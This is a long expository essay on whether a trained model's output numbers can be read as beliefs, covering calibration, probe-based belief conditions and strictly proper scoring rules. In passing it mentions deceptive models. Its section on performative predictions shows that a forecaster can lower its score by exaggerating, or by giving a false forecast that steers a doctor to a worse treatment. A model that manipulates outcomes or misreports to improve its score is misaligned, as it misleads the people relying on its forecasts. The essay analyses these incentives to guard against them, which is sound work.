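# When a trained model's output numbers can be read as beliefs

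## What a belief is, and which numbers a model gives out

Machine-learning models give many of their results as numbers between 0 and 1. A weather model gives 0.7 for rain tomorrow, a medical classifier gives 0.3 for a tumour in a scan, and a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text, gives a probability for every piece of text that might come next. People often read such numbers as credences, which are degrees of belief in a proposition, expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. On this reading, the weather model is 70% sure of rain. Whether a model's number can be read as a credence depends on how engineers trained the model, what its last layer can express, which event the number concerns, and whether the model acts on it.

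An invented example shows the difficulty. A user asks a language model whether Lake Ladoga is larger than Lake Onega. Both lakes are in north-west Russia, and the answer is yes. The user also wants to know how sure the model is, and tries four ways of finding out:

- **Token probability.** The user reads off the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as the first word of its answer. It is 0.92.
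- **Stated confidence.** The user asks the model how confident it is, and the model writes "85%".
- **Sampled agreement.** The user puts the question ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, and lets the model reason a little before it answers. Seven of the ten answers are yes.
- **A bet.** The user offers the model 2 points if Ladoga is larger, against a loss of 3 points if it is not. The model declines.

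With a credence of p, the bet has an expected gain of 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, which is positive only when p is above 0.6. An agent that cared only about expected points would take the bet at a credence of 0.7, 0.85 or 0.92. The refusal therefore doesn't fit any of the other three readings, which also disagree with each other. This leaves open which of the four, if any, is the model's credence.

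### Belief and credence in people

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains, the object of that attitude is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. A credence that Lake Ladoga is larger than Lake Onega likewise attaches to a proposition, however the question is worded, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text.

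Credence has been closely tied to action from the start. In 1926, Frank Ramsey described the degree of a belief as roughly the extent to which someone is prepared to act on it, and treated betting as a way to measure it. Bruno de Finetti went further and held that a credence is just a pattern of betting. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the same divide as one between mentalists and behaviourists. Mentalists think a credence is a real psychological state that causes behaviour together with what the agent wants, while behaviourists think it is a formal construct that an observer works out from the agent's choices, provided those choices are consistent enough.

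Both camps can use money to measure people's beliefs. An experimenter can let the subject choose between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q, or can pay for forecasts by a strictly proper scoring rule, a formula under which an honest report earns the most on average. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that neither method carries over to a language model, because it cannot receive the payment and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. The declined bet on Ladoga might therefore come from a credence below 0.6, but it might equally come from caution, from training that discourages gambling, or from points meaning nothing to the model.

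### Where the model's numbers come from

An LLM works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. For any input, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score, the logit, can be any real number, and a higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which makes every result positive and makes them sum to 1. If xₖ is the logit of token k, its probability is

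pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the user can choose when generating text. Training typically uses T = 1. Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only possible tokens. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.92 at T = 1, its logit exceeds that of "No" by ln(0.92/0.08), or about 2.44. With no change inside the network, the same two logits give "Yes" a probability of 0.77 at T = 2 and 0.99 at T = 0.5. To write a whole answer, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats.

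Training shapes the logits by adjusting the network's internal parameters in small steps to lower a loss, which is a number that is lower when the output better matches the right answer. In next-token prediction, the right answer is the token that came next in some existing document, and training doesn't check whether that document is correct about, for example, the size of a lake. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.92 and "No" 0.08, the loss is about 0.08 if "Yes" came next and about 2.5 if "No" did.

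A model that has had only this training is a base model. The chat assistants that most people use have also gone through post-training, which trains a base model to follow instructions, please raters or solve tasks whose answers are checked. In the form that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, the model writes several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Usually a second model eventually learns to predict the ratings and does some of the rating. So when a base model and an assistant both give "Yes" a probability of 0.92, the two numbers result from different training, even though both models use the same softmax function.

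### Calibration is a different property

Many people first test such a number for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% are true. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so nobody can tell from the Ladoga question alone whether 85% was well calibrated. To find out, one would have to gather a few hundred answers at 85% and count how many were right.

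A calibrated number need not express a belief. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" to 600 of 1,000 questions about pairs of lakes. A program that prints "60%" every time without reading the question is perfectly calibrated on this set, because exactly 60% of the claims it gives 60% are true. It would also print "60%" if someone asked whether Ladoga is larger than a garden pond. Stephanie Lin and colleagues, quoted by Keeling and Street, describe a subtler case in which a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. Its numbers would then be that person's rather than its own.

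A belief does not have to be calibrated. A man might answer 200 quiz questions, say each time that he is 95% sure, and get 140 right, when good calibration would require about 190. If he bets money at the odds he names and every wrong answer surprises him, he has beliefs but is badly overconfident in them.

Temperature gives another reason to think that calibration isn't what makes a number a credence. If a model is overconfident, raising T from 1 to 2 may well improve its calibration, since it lowers a probability of 0.92 to 0.77. If calibration made a number a credence, a user could change what the model believes by changing a setting outside the model.

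Some uses of a model's numbers don't depend on whether the numbers are beliefs. For example, a hospital needs only calibrated numbers to estimate how many flagged scans will turn out to show tumours. The question matters when someone wants to claim that a model knew better than its output indicated.

### Four conditions on a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what belief requires besides calibration, but they ask it about a model's internal representations rather than its output numbers. They look inside the model because behaviour is a poor guide where bets cannot be used to measure belief, whereas researchers can read and alter every internal value and reset the model's memory at will. The usual tool is a probe, a separate and much smaller model that takes in some of the network's internal values while it processes a sentence and judges whether the network treats the sentence as true.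 They compare using a probe to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. On their account, an internal representation is belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the verdicts should mostly be right on easy, settled questions, where the model ought to know the answer. This is consistent with the case of the overconfident quiz player, because the condition doesn't cover harder questions. Similarly, someone learning to interpret a speaker of an unknown language starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but doesn't assume this about monetary policy. The condition is there because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. If the model's internal verdicts are poor and its performance doesn't suffer, there is little point in calling those verdicts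 beliefs.

A probe can be accurate without detecting truth, because in any usable set of test sentences, being true coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that scored well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give, which showed that the probes had found something other than truth.

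Coherence requires that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, at least roughly, and that rewording a sentence does not change them. If the model's credence that Ladoga is larger than Onega is 0.92, its credence that Ladoga is not larger should be 0.08, and its credence that Ladoga is larger and Paris is in France should be no more than 0.92. Researchers can check this without knowing whether the claims are true. No one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the model's credences for "even" and "odd" should sum to 1. Again the condition is too weak by itself, because numbers that track whether most Westerners believe a claim can pass much the same checks as numbers that track whether it is true. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni which found that models cannot report their credence in a claim in a way that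 satisfies basic axioms of probability.

Uniformity requires one method of reading the representation to work for lakes, arithmetic and job applicants alike. People most want a model's opinion on questions that have no agreed answers, such as whether climate change will cause a global recession by 2050. No one can test a probe's accuracy on these questions, so the only reason to trust it there would be that it works the same way on every subject. There is weak evidence that it does not. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the internal pattern separating true from false can differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a pragmatic condition, which better decoding methods may make easier to meet.

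The last condition, use, is that the model should draw on the representation to produce its output. Researchers test this by altering the model's internal values and checking how the output changes. Suppose a prompt says that it is raining and offers an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes the model choose the newspaper, the model was relying on that representation. Such tests are harder to design for belief than for grammar, because what an agent does with a belief depends on its goals. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs, but they would write quite different things.

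None of the four readings on Ladoga meets these conditions merely by being a number between 0 and 1. The user can next test the readings against the conditions by rewording the question, negating it, asking about other subjects, and checking whether the answer affects anything else the model does.

### Belief as whatever best predicts behaviour

Other philosophers attribute beliefs without looking inside the system. According to interpretationism, a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict its actions, on the assumption that it acts rationally. For example, if an alien of unknown construction settled in the United States, worked as a tax lawyer and followed football, it would seem natural to credit it with beliefs about filing deadlines and field goals before anyone had examined its head. The view's two best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Dennett accepts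 that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs if attributing them gives a simple and fairly accurate way to predict its moves. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), who apply the view to language models, stress that it requires neither consciousness nor intelligence.

On this view, the model's credence about Ladoga is the number that makes the best sense of all four readings, and of answers the user has not yet asked for. It may differ from all four. A credence of 0.55 would explain the declined bet but not the "85%". A credence of 0.8 combined with a reluctance to gamble would explain both. With so little evidence, the two accounts may do equally well. Observing more of the model's behaviour usually narrows the choice, but Dennett and Davidson both accept that when two accounts do equally well, there is sometimes no fact about which is correct.

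Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They found that one inferred number predicts the most capable models' responses to 16 different prompts about the same case well, but predicts weaker models' responses much less well. The weaker models also often required a higher probability when a decision was framed as a bet, which is another reason not to take the refusal over Ladoga at face value. Herrmann and Levinstein thought behaviour gave too little evidence for finding beliefs in LLMs. That now looks too pessimistic for the strongest current models, though predicting their behaviour well leaves open whether anything inside the network meets Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions.

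### Whether the measurements could miss

Keeling and Street defend three claims about researchers' statements that a model has a given level of confidence. Their semantic claim is that researchers generally mean these statements literally. Researchers attribute confidence about films and chemistry as well as about which word comes next, so the statements are not just shorthand for token probabilities. Researchers also worry about models that merely imitate a calibrated person, and they would have no reason to if they meant only that someone had extracted a usable probability from the model.

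The metaphysical claim is that LLMs plausibly have credences, though the evidence so far is inconclusive. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the familiar objection that a model cannot believe anything because it "only" predicts the next word. They argue that we cannot infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans sometimes track the truth because doing so helps. Keeling and Street grant that probes can recover truth-values from a network's internal values better than chance, but say this does not show that the model has credences. The information could belong to some other attitude, and even a belief-like representation of true and false need not include a numerical degree of confidence.

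Keeling and Street argue that even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may not capture them accurately. A stated "85%" is sampled from a probability distribution over tokens, and another sample might have been "90%" or "75%". How often sampled answers agree depends on the sampling settings as well as on the model. Top-p sampling, a common scheme, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and "Yes" has a probability of 0.92, "Yes" is the only token in the set, so ten one-word answers out of ten would be "Yes". Keeling and Street suggest setting both the temperature and the threshold to 1, which leaves the learned probabilities undistorted, but they still see no established reason why the spread of answers should match a credence.

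Reading token probabilities as beliefs requires a rule for turning the probabilities of words into the probability of a proposition. Suppose the remaining 0.08 in the example is split into 0.04 for "No", 0.01 for "Sure" and "Absolutely" together, 0.02 for "Probably" and 0.01 for irrelevant tokens. Counting only "Yes" gives 0.92, and adding the other affirmative words gives 0.93. Dividing that by the total for all words that affirm or deny, 0.93/0.97, gives 0.96. There is no rule for counting "Probably", which has a token probability but also expresses a degree of confidence itself. Rewording the question (for example, "Is it true that Ladoga is larger than Onega?") may change all of these figures.

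Some of these objections matter more than others. Chance variation in single replies averages out over many, but ten are too few, because seven yeses in ten are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Temperature has a natural default. The choice between 0.92 and 0.96 will rarely change a decision. Sensitivity to wording is more serious, because a credence is supposed to attach to a proposition, not the sentence expressing it, and this raises Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition again. The most serious objection is the missing link between measurement and credence. Smolin and Wilder supply part of that link for capable models by showing that different kinds of answer move together, as if they reflected a single quantity.

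### Questions to put to a number, in order

A reader with a number such as 0.92 can work through five questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. What does the loss reward? Depending on the formula, the best output in training may be a probability, an average, a median or just the most likely value.
2. What can the output head hold? The head is the last part of the network, which turns internal values into the numbers it gives out, and some heads have no room for the quantity that people read off them.
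3. Which event does the number concern? The 0.92 is the probability that "Yes" comes next in a text, which is at least one step away from the probability that Ladoga is larger.
4. What did later training change? Post-training can move token probabilities and stated confidence for reasons that have nothing to do with lakes.
5. Does the number guide action? If the model says 85% and turns down a bet that needs only 60%, the user has to find out which of the two its other choices follow.

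## Which quantity the training loss rewards

The best single temperature for a weather forecaster to predict for tomorrow depends on how her employer grades her. Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, recounts how the meteorologist Glenn Brier and a colleague described this problem in 1951. If the employer counts exact hits, she should name the most probable temperature. If the employer averages the sizes of her errors, she should name the median, and if the employer averages the squared errors, she should name the mean. Brier proposed that forecasters state probabilities instead, and that these be graded by a formula under which nobody can expect to gain by stating probabilities other than the ones they believe.

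A training loss scores a model's output in much the same way. So to interpret an output of 0.92, we have to work out which output would have had the lowest expected loss in training.

### Proper and strictly proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a reported probability once the outcome is in. Suppose an event has a true probability of p and someone reports q. If the rule pays S(q, 1) when the event happens and S(q, 0) when it does not, the expected score is

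p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0)

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if no report q has a higher expected score than the honest one, q = p, whatever p is. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, a false report may have the same expected score as the honest one. A loss is a score with its sign reversed, so for a loss to be proper, the honest report must have the lowest expected loss.

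The Brier loss is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. (Brier's own formula adds up the squares for both outcomes, which doubles the loss but leaves the best report the same.) The expected loss and its slope are

L(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

L′(q) = −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2(q − p)

The slope is negative when q is below p, zero when q equals p, and positive when q is above p, so the expected loss has its only minimum where q equals the true probability p. The expected loss also equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the loss added by reporting a q that differs from p. The second comes from the uncertainty of the event itself and remains even when q equals p.

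The log loss is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. It is the usual loss for language models. Here

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

L′(q) = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The denominator is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the slope again changes sign only at q = p, and both losses are therefore strictly proper.

### Five losses at a true probability of 0.7

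The table gives the expected loss of seven reports when the true probability is 0.7. Absolute error is the distance between the report and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero-one loss is 0 if the report is on the same side of 0.5 as the outcome and 1 if it is on the other side. A coin toss decides the loss for a report of exactly 0.5. Hinge loss, which engineers use to train classifiers called support vector machines, applies to any real score s. It is max(0, 1 − s) if the event happens and max(0, 1 + s) if it does not. The table converts each report q to a score by s = 2q − 1.

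| Report q | Brier | Log | Absolute error | Zero-one | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | infinite | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.632 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | **0.21** | **0.611** | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.639 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** | 0.30 | **0.60** |

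Only the Brier and log losses are lowest at the true probability, 0.7. The expected absolute error is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. The best report would also be 1 if the true probability were 0.55 or 0.95, so an output of 1 from a model trained this way means only "more likely than not". The hinge column is exactly twice the absolute-error column and has the same best report. Scores above 1, which the table leaves out, increase the expected hinge loss.

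Under zero-one loss, a system that can output only 0 or 1 does best to output 1 when the event is more likely than not. If it can output any number from 0 to 1, 0.51 and 0.99 do equally well, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. The output is then not identifiable, meaning that the data and the training objective do not determine it uniquely. Engineers rarely train on zero-one loss directly, because it is flat almost everywhere and so does not show which small adjustments would improve the model. But they often choose between finished models by accuracy, which is effectively the same criterion and does not distinguish a correct answer given with 0.51 from one given with 0.99.

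The table also shows that a strictly proper loss can penalize a misreport only slightly. Under the Brier loss, reporting 0.8 instead of the honest 0.7 raises the expected loss by only 0.01. Strict properness determines where the minimum is, but not how strongly training will pull an output towards it.

Small changes to a formula can move the minimum. Norton considers losses that replace the square in Brier's formula with another exponent, n. For a binary event and n above 1, setting the slope to zero gives best odds of

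q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(n − 1))

With p = 0.7, the best report is about 0.60 for an exponent of 3 and about 0.84 for an exponent of 1.5. Only an exponent of 2 gives 0.7. All of these formulas penalise confident errors and look like reasonable measures of accuracy.

### How all strictly proper rules are built

There is a general recipe. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised the proper rules for a finite number of outcomes in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery completed the general version in 2007, after Savage had used such rules in 1971 as a foundation for subjective probability. For a binary event, take a convex function G, one whose graph curves upwards or is straight, and let G′ be its slope. Then set

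S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q)

Every proper rule has this form, apart from some irregular cases with infinite scores, and the rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight stretches. The expected score of a report q is G(q) + (p − q)G′(q), which is the height at p of the tangent to G at q. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so no report can score more than G(p) in expectation, and the honest report, q = p, scores exactly that.

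For the Brier score, G(q) = q² − q. At p = 0.7, the curve's height is −0.21. If a forecaster reports 1, their expected score lies on the tangent at 1, whose height at 0.7 is −0.30. These two heights are the Brier losses in the table with their signs reversed.

Gneiting and Raftery also describe an equivalent form, due to Schervish, that is easier to connect with decisions. In this form, a forecast has many users, each of whom acts only if the probability exceeds a personal threshold, such as 20% for carrying an umbrella or 90% for cancelling a wedding. A proper rule is a weighted sum of the losses from their mistakes. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. A rule is strictly proper only if every interval of thresholds has some weight, so zero-one loss, which puts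 all its weight on 0.5, is not strictly proper.

Language models nearly always train on the log loss, although many other strictly proper rules are available. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains that, with more than two outcomes, the log loss is the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability of what actually happened. The Brier score also needs the probabilities of all the other outcomes. For whole texts, this makes it infeasible to compute, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. The paper gets around this by scoring one token at a time.

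### Checking a rule that someone calls strictly proper

Authors sometimes get this property wrong, and a reader can check it in a few lines. Suppose a rule pays f(q) for a right answer given with confidence q, and g(q) for a wrong one. At the honest report the expected score must be flat, so pf′(p) + (1 − p)g′(p) = 0 for every p. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses the same condition in the form

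f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q

for all q between 0 and 1. If h(q) is the common value, the slope of the expected score is (q − p)h(q). A positive h would make the score rise as the report moved away from p, so h must not be positive anywhere. For the log score, both sides equal −1/(q(1 − q)), which is always negative, so the rule passes.

In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays a game of 50 multiple-choice questions, states a confidence q each time and sees its score. A record of the game then goes into the prompt before new questions. With k answer options, the main scoring rule gives log₂(kq) for a right answer and log₂(k(1 − q)/(k − 1)) for a wrong one. *REHEARSE* correctly proves that this rule is strictly proper.

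For comparison they constructed a symmetric linear rule, which pays q − 1/k for a right answer and −(q − 1/k) for a wrong one. They write that it "keeps strict properness". But the expected score is

p(q − 1/k) − (1 − p)(q − 1/k) = (2p − 1)(q − 1/k)

The expected score is a straight line in q. Reports must lie between 1/k and 0.99, so the best report is one of those two limits unless p is exactly 0.5, when all reports tie. With four options and a true probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 scores 0.18 on average, while reporting 0.99 scores 0.296. If the true probability is 0.4, reporting 0.4 scores −0.03 on average, while reporting 0.25 scores 0. The rule is therefore not proper. It also fails the derivative test, whose two sides, 1/(q − 1) and −1/q, are equal only at q = 0.5.

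Under a strictly proper rule, a small increase in confidence beyond q must lower the score after a wrong answer by q/(1 − q) times as much as it raises it after a right one. That ratio is 1 at a confidence of 0.5 and 9 at 0.9. The linear rule mistakenly keeps it at 1 for every confidence, which may be an easy mistake to make because treating right and wrong answers symmetrically sounds fair.

### Means, medians and most likely values

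The same method works for outputs that are not probabilities. The elicited quantity of a loss is the feature of the outcome distribution that minimises the expected loss. Suppose a bus is on time with probability 0.4, five minutes late with probability 0.3, and thirty minutes late with probability 0.3, and a model has to output one number, a, for the delay.

- **Squared error.** The slope of the expected loss is 2(a − mean), so the best output is the mean, 10.5 minutes.
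- **Absolute error.** Raising a slightly increases the loss whenever the bus is earlier than a and lowers it whenever the bus is later. The two effects balance at the median, which is 5 minutes.
- **Zero-one loss.** If only an exact hit counts, the expected loss is 1 minus the probability of a, so the best output is the most likely value, 0 minutes.

Three models could therefore learn everything there is to know about this bus and still output 10.5, 5 and 0 respectively, and none of them would be wrong. A passenger couldn't tell from any one of these numbers how likely a long wait is.

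Squared error rewards predicting the mean, and absolute error the median, which explains the columns of the earlier table. If an event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, its mean is its probability, so squared error recovers 0.7. The median and the most likely value are both 1, so absolute error gives 1. Other losses also reward predicting the mean. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) states that a loss does so exactly when it belongs to a family called the Bregman functions.

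Some features of a distribution have no loss that elicits them. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) cites a proof by Heinrich that no loss elicits the mode, or most likely value, of a continuous quantity if its distribution can have any shape. For counts, such as the number of accidents, zero-one loss is essentially the only loss that elicits the mode.

The same check applies to scores for a model's stated uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion from statistics that adds the squared error of a forecast's mean to the variance that the forecast states. A forecaster always gets the best score by stating a variance of zero, even when uncertain, although the criterion appears to reward forecasts that are both accurate and precise. Users would therefore learn nothing from the claims of certainty made by a model trained on it.

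### What the best output leaves open

If the loss is strictly proper and the output head can express any probability, the output with the lowest expected loss is the probability of the outcome given the input, in the population the training data came from. *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network* (Xie, 2025) describes this probability as the belief of an ideal observer who knows the process that generated the data and sees only the model's input.

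A tumour classifier might use only one feature, a dark spot that appears in 80% of scans with tumours and 10% of healthy ones. If 30% of patients in the training data have a tumour, the best output for a scan with a spot is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or about 0.77. If a clinic then uses the model for general screening, where 1% of people have a tumour, the correct probability for the same scan is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.099), or about 0.07. The model would still output 0.77, which is optimal for the training population but about ten times too high for the person being screened. Even in the training hospital, a model that also used the patient's age would have a different best output.

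The model must also be able to tell relevant cases apart. If it has to give the same output for two equally large groups whose true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, both the Brier and log losses are lowest at 0.7, which matches the overall average but is wrong for every individual.

The amount of data also matters. Gneiting and Raftery's guarantee that estimates reach the truth applies only as the number of observations grows without limit. In practice, each scan usually appears in the training data with one label. If that label is "tumour", the loss on that scan alone is lowest when the model outputs 1, even under a strictly proper scoring rule. The model outputs intermediate probabilities because it has to give similar scans similar outputs, and some of those scans are healthy. A network large enough to memorise each scan can avoid this constraint and become overconfident.

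Engineers sometimes shift the optimum on purpose. In label smoothing, they mix the recorded outcomes with a uniform distribution to discourage extreme outputs. With two outcomes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, a true probability of 0.7 gives a best output of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.05, or 0.68. With 100 outcomes and the same factor, the best output for an outcome that is certain is 0.901. A reader who knows the smoothing factor can undo the shift, at least when the model's outputs are at the optimum.

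Finally, training may stop short of the optimum, and where it stops can depend on the loss. Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with the log, Brier and spherical scores, which are all strictly proper and so share an optimum. Training with the log score was fastest and gave the best results on all three datasets, while the Brier score was slowest and worst. The researchers suspect that the log score's steeper slope early in training helped, and that their settings may have favoured it. They measured text quality rather than the accuracy of the probabilities, but the experiment shows that losses with the same optimum can produce different models.

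### Training on a score and offering one

Scoring rules can be used to elicit a person's probabilities or to train a network, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Bruno de Finetti imagined using such a rule to decide how much to pay a geologist for stating the probability that a well will strike oil. The geologist understands the rule, wants the fee and chooses what to say. A network in training doesn't need to know the rule or want anything, because the training algorithm adjusts its parameters directly.

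When an agent chooses what to report, strict properness guarantees honesty only if the agent maximises the expected score. Suppose a forecaster is paid one dollar minus her Brier loss, and she is risk-averse because her utility is the square root of the payment. If she believes that rain has a probability of 0.7, her best report is about 0.65, because moving towards 0.5 narrows the gap between her good and bad payments. An employer who knows how she values money can adjust the payments to correct for this. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* concludes that one needs to know everything that shapes an agent's attitude to uncertainty before using a proper rule to elicit its belief. An agent who doesn't care about the payment has no reason to be honest or dishonest, and may report anything.

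Norton also points out that reported probabilities can be coherent when the attitudes behind them are not. Suppose a person's private degrees of belief are 0.6 for rain and 0.3 for no rain, which don't add up to 1. Her best reports under the Brier score are still 0.67 and 0.33, the same numbers rescaled. For a classifier with a softmax, the reported probabilities are even weaker evidence of coherence, because the softmax makes any set of outputs sum to 1.

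When a user describes a scoring rule in a prompt, a language model is in the geologist's position rather than that of a network in training. In Jessica Hullman's satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a speaker tells a hostile audience that models train on scoring rules such as the log loss, but that it isn't clear they would react to one in a prompt.

In the REHEARSE experiments, Fang and colleagues compared their log and linear rules on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, using two sets of test questions and five repetitions. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, differed by only 0.011 on average. Because the linear rule is improper, this small difference suggests that the models weren't maximising points. A model that maximised points under the linear rule would have moved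 to 25% or 99% in the game, and a record of such reports would be a poor guide to calibration. Fang and colleagues instead infer that users can pick whichever proper rule is more convenient, which wrongly treats the linear rule as proper.

Most of the benefit probably came from something other than the incentive. Besides the points, the record in the prompt contained the correct answers, the model's running accuracy, its average confidence and a label such as "overconfident". A model could lower its confidence in response to that label, regardless of the points. A test that showed only the points would help to separate the two effects. When engineers use a score as a reward in further training, how the model responds to points in a prompt matters much less, and whether the scoring rule is strictly proper matters a great deal.

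### Predictions that change the outcome

All the derivations so far hold p fixed while q varies. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. The assumption fails for performative predictions, which influence the event they are about. For example, if a newspaper's model forecasts a run on a bank, readers may withdraw their money in response.

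Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a report honest in such a case if it matches the probability that the event has once the report is out. Suppose that after a forecast of q, the probability of a bank run is

0.7 + 0.3(q − 0.7) = 0.49 + 0.3q

Suppose that reporting q gives the run a probability of 0.49 + 0.3q. The only honest report is 0.7, because it is the only report that equals the resulting probability. The expected Brier loss is 0.49 − 0.68q + 0.4q², which is lowest at q = 0.85. The run then has a probability of 0.745, so the forecast is about ten points too high, yet its expected loss is 0.201 instead of 0.21. The exaggeration lowers the loss because it makes the event more predictable. If the coefficient on q were 0.5 instead of 0.3 and the honest report were still 0.7, the best report would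 be 1, although the run would then have a probability of only 0.85. The Brier score, though strictly proper, would then drive the output to an extreme, as absolute error does when the forecast doesn't affect the event.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the report with the best expected score is almost never honest unless it is 0 or 1. For two outcomes, they can design scoring rules whose best reports are as close to honest as one likes, provided the report's influence on the outcome has a known limit. But these rules are impractical because the stakes must vary enormously between one probability and another. No rule can achieve this closeness for three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. He proposes a simple class of rules for binary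 events that avoids this in his model, which includes audits.

The training method affects whether a model's forecasts are honest. Suppose engineers publish a forecast of 0.85, record how often runs follow, and retrain the model on those records as though its forecasts had no influence. Its best output on the new data is 0.745. Repeating the process gives 0.714, then 0.704, and the outputs settle at the honest 0.7. Oesterheld and colleagues show that methods that hold outcomes fixed while adjusting the prediction lead to honest reports under suitable conditions. The exaggerated 0.85 is best only for a system whose training or planning counts the forecast's effect on the outcome. Pretraining on existing documents doesn't count any such effect, because a prediction can't change text that already exists.

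Honesty still doesn't single out a good forecast. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all be honest, since each would bring about the probability it states. With repeated retraining, a model that starts just below 0.6 drifts to 0.1, and one that starts just above drifts to 0.9. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so it is the same whether the forecast makes the bank likely to survive or likely to fail.

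In other cases, no report is honest. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a government that responds to a forecast of many Covid-19 cases by imposing restrictions, which prevent those cases. They suggest forecasting separately what would happen with and without restrictions, because the forecast then no longer affects the probabilities it states.

That makes an honest forecast possible, but a forecaster may still gain by giving a false one. Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%, and a doctor always picks the treatment with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster expects a Brier loss of 0.25, because the doctor chooses A. If the forecaster instead claims that A cures only 20%, the doctor chooses B and the expected loss drops to about 0.19. Nobody tries A, so the false forecast is never checked against a result. One remedy, which Boeken and colleagues prove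 correct, is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the patient does, and to add a strictly proper score small enough that the forecaster never gains by steering the doctor to the worse treatment.

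## Whether the output head can hold the quantity

A strictly proper loss rewards reporting the true probability, but a reader may want something else from the network, such as the chance of a draw or how strongly the data support that probability. The output head must be able to represent that quantity, and the training objective must determine its value.

An output head is degenerate for a quantity in either of two cases. The quantity may not be identifiable, meaning that other values would do equally well in training, or the training optimum may push the quantity to a constant or an extreme regardless of the uncertainty. A head that is degenerate for one quantity can still be sound for another.

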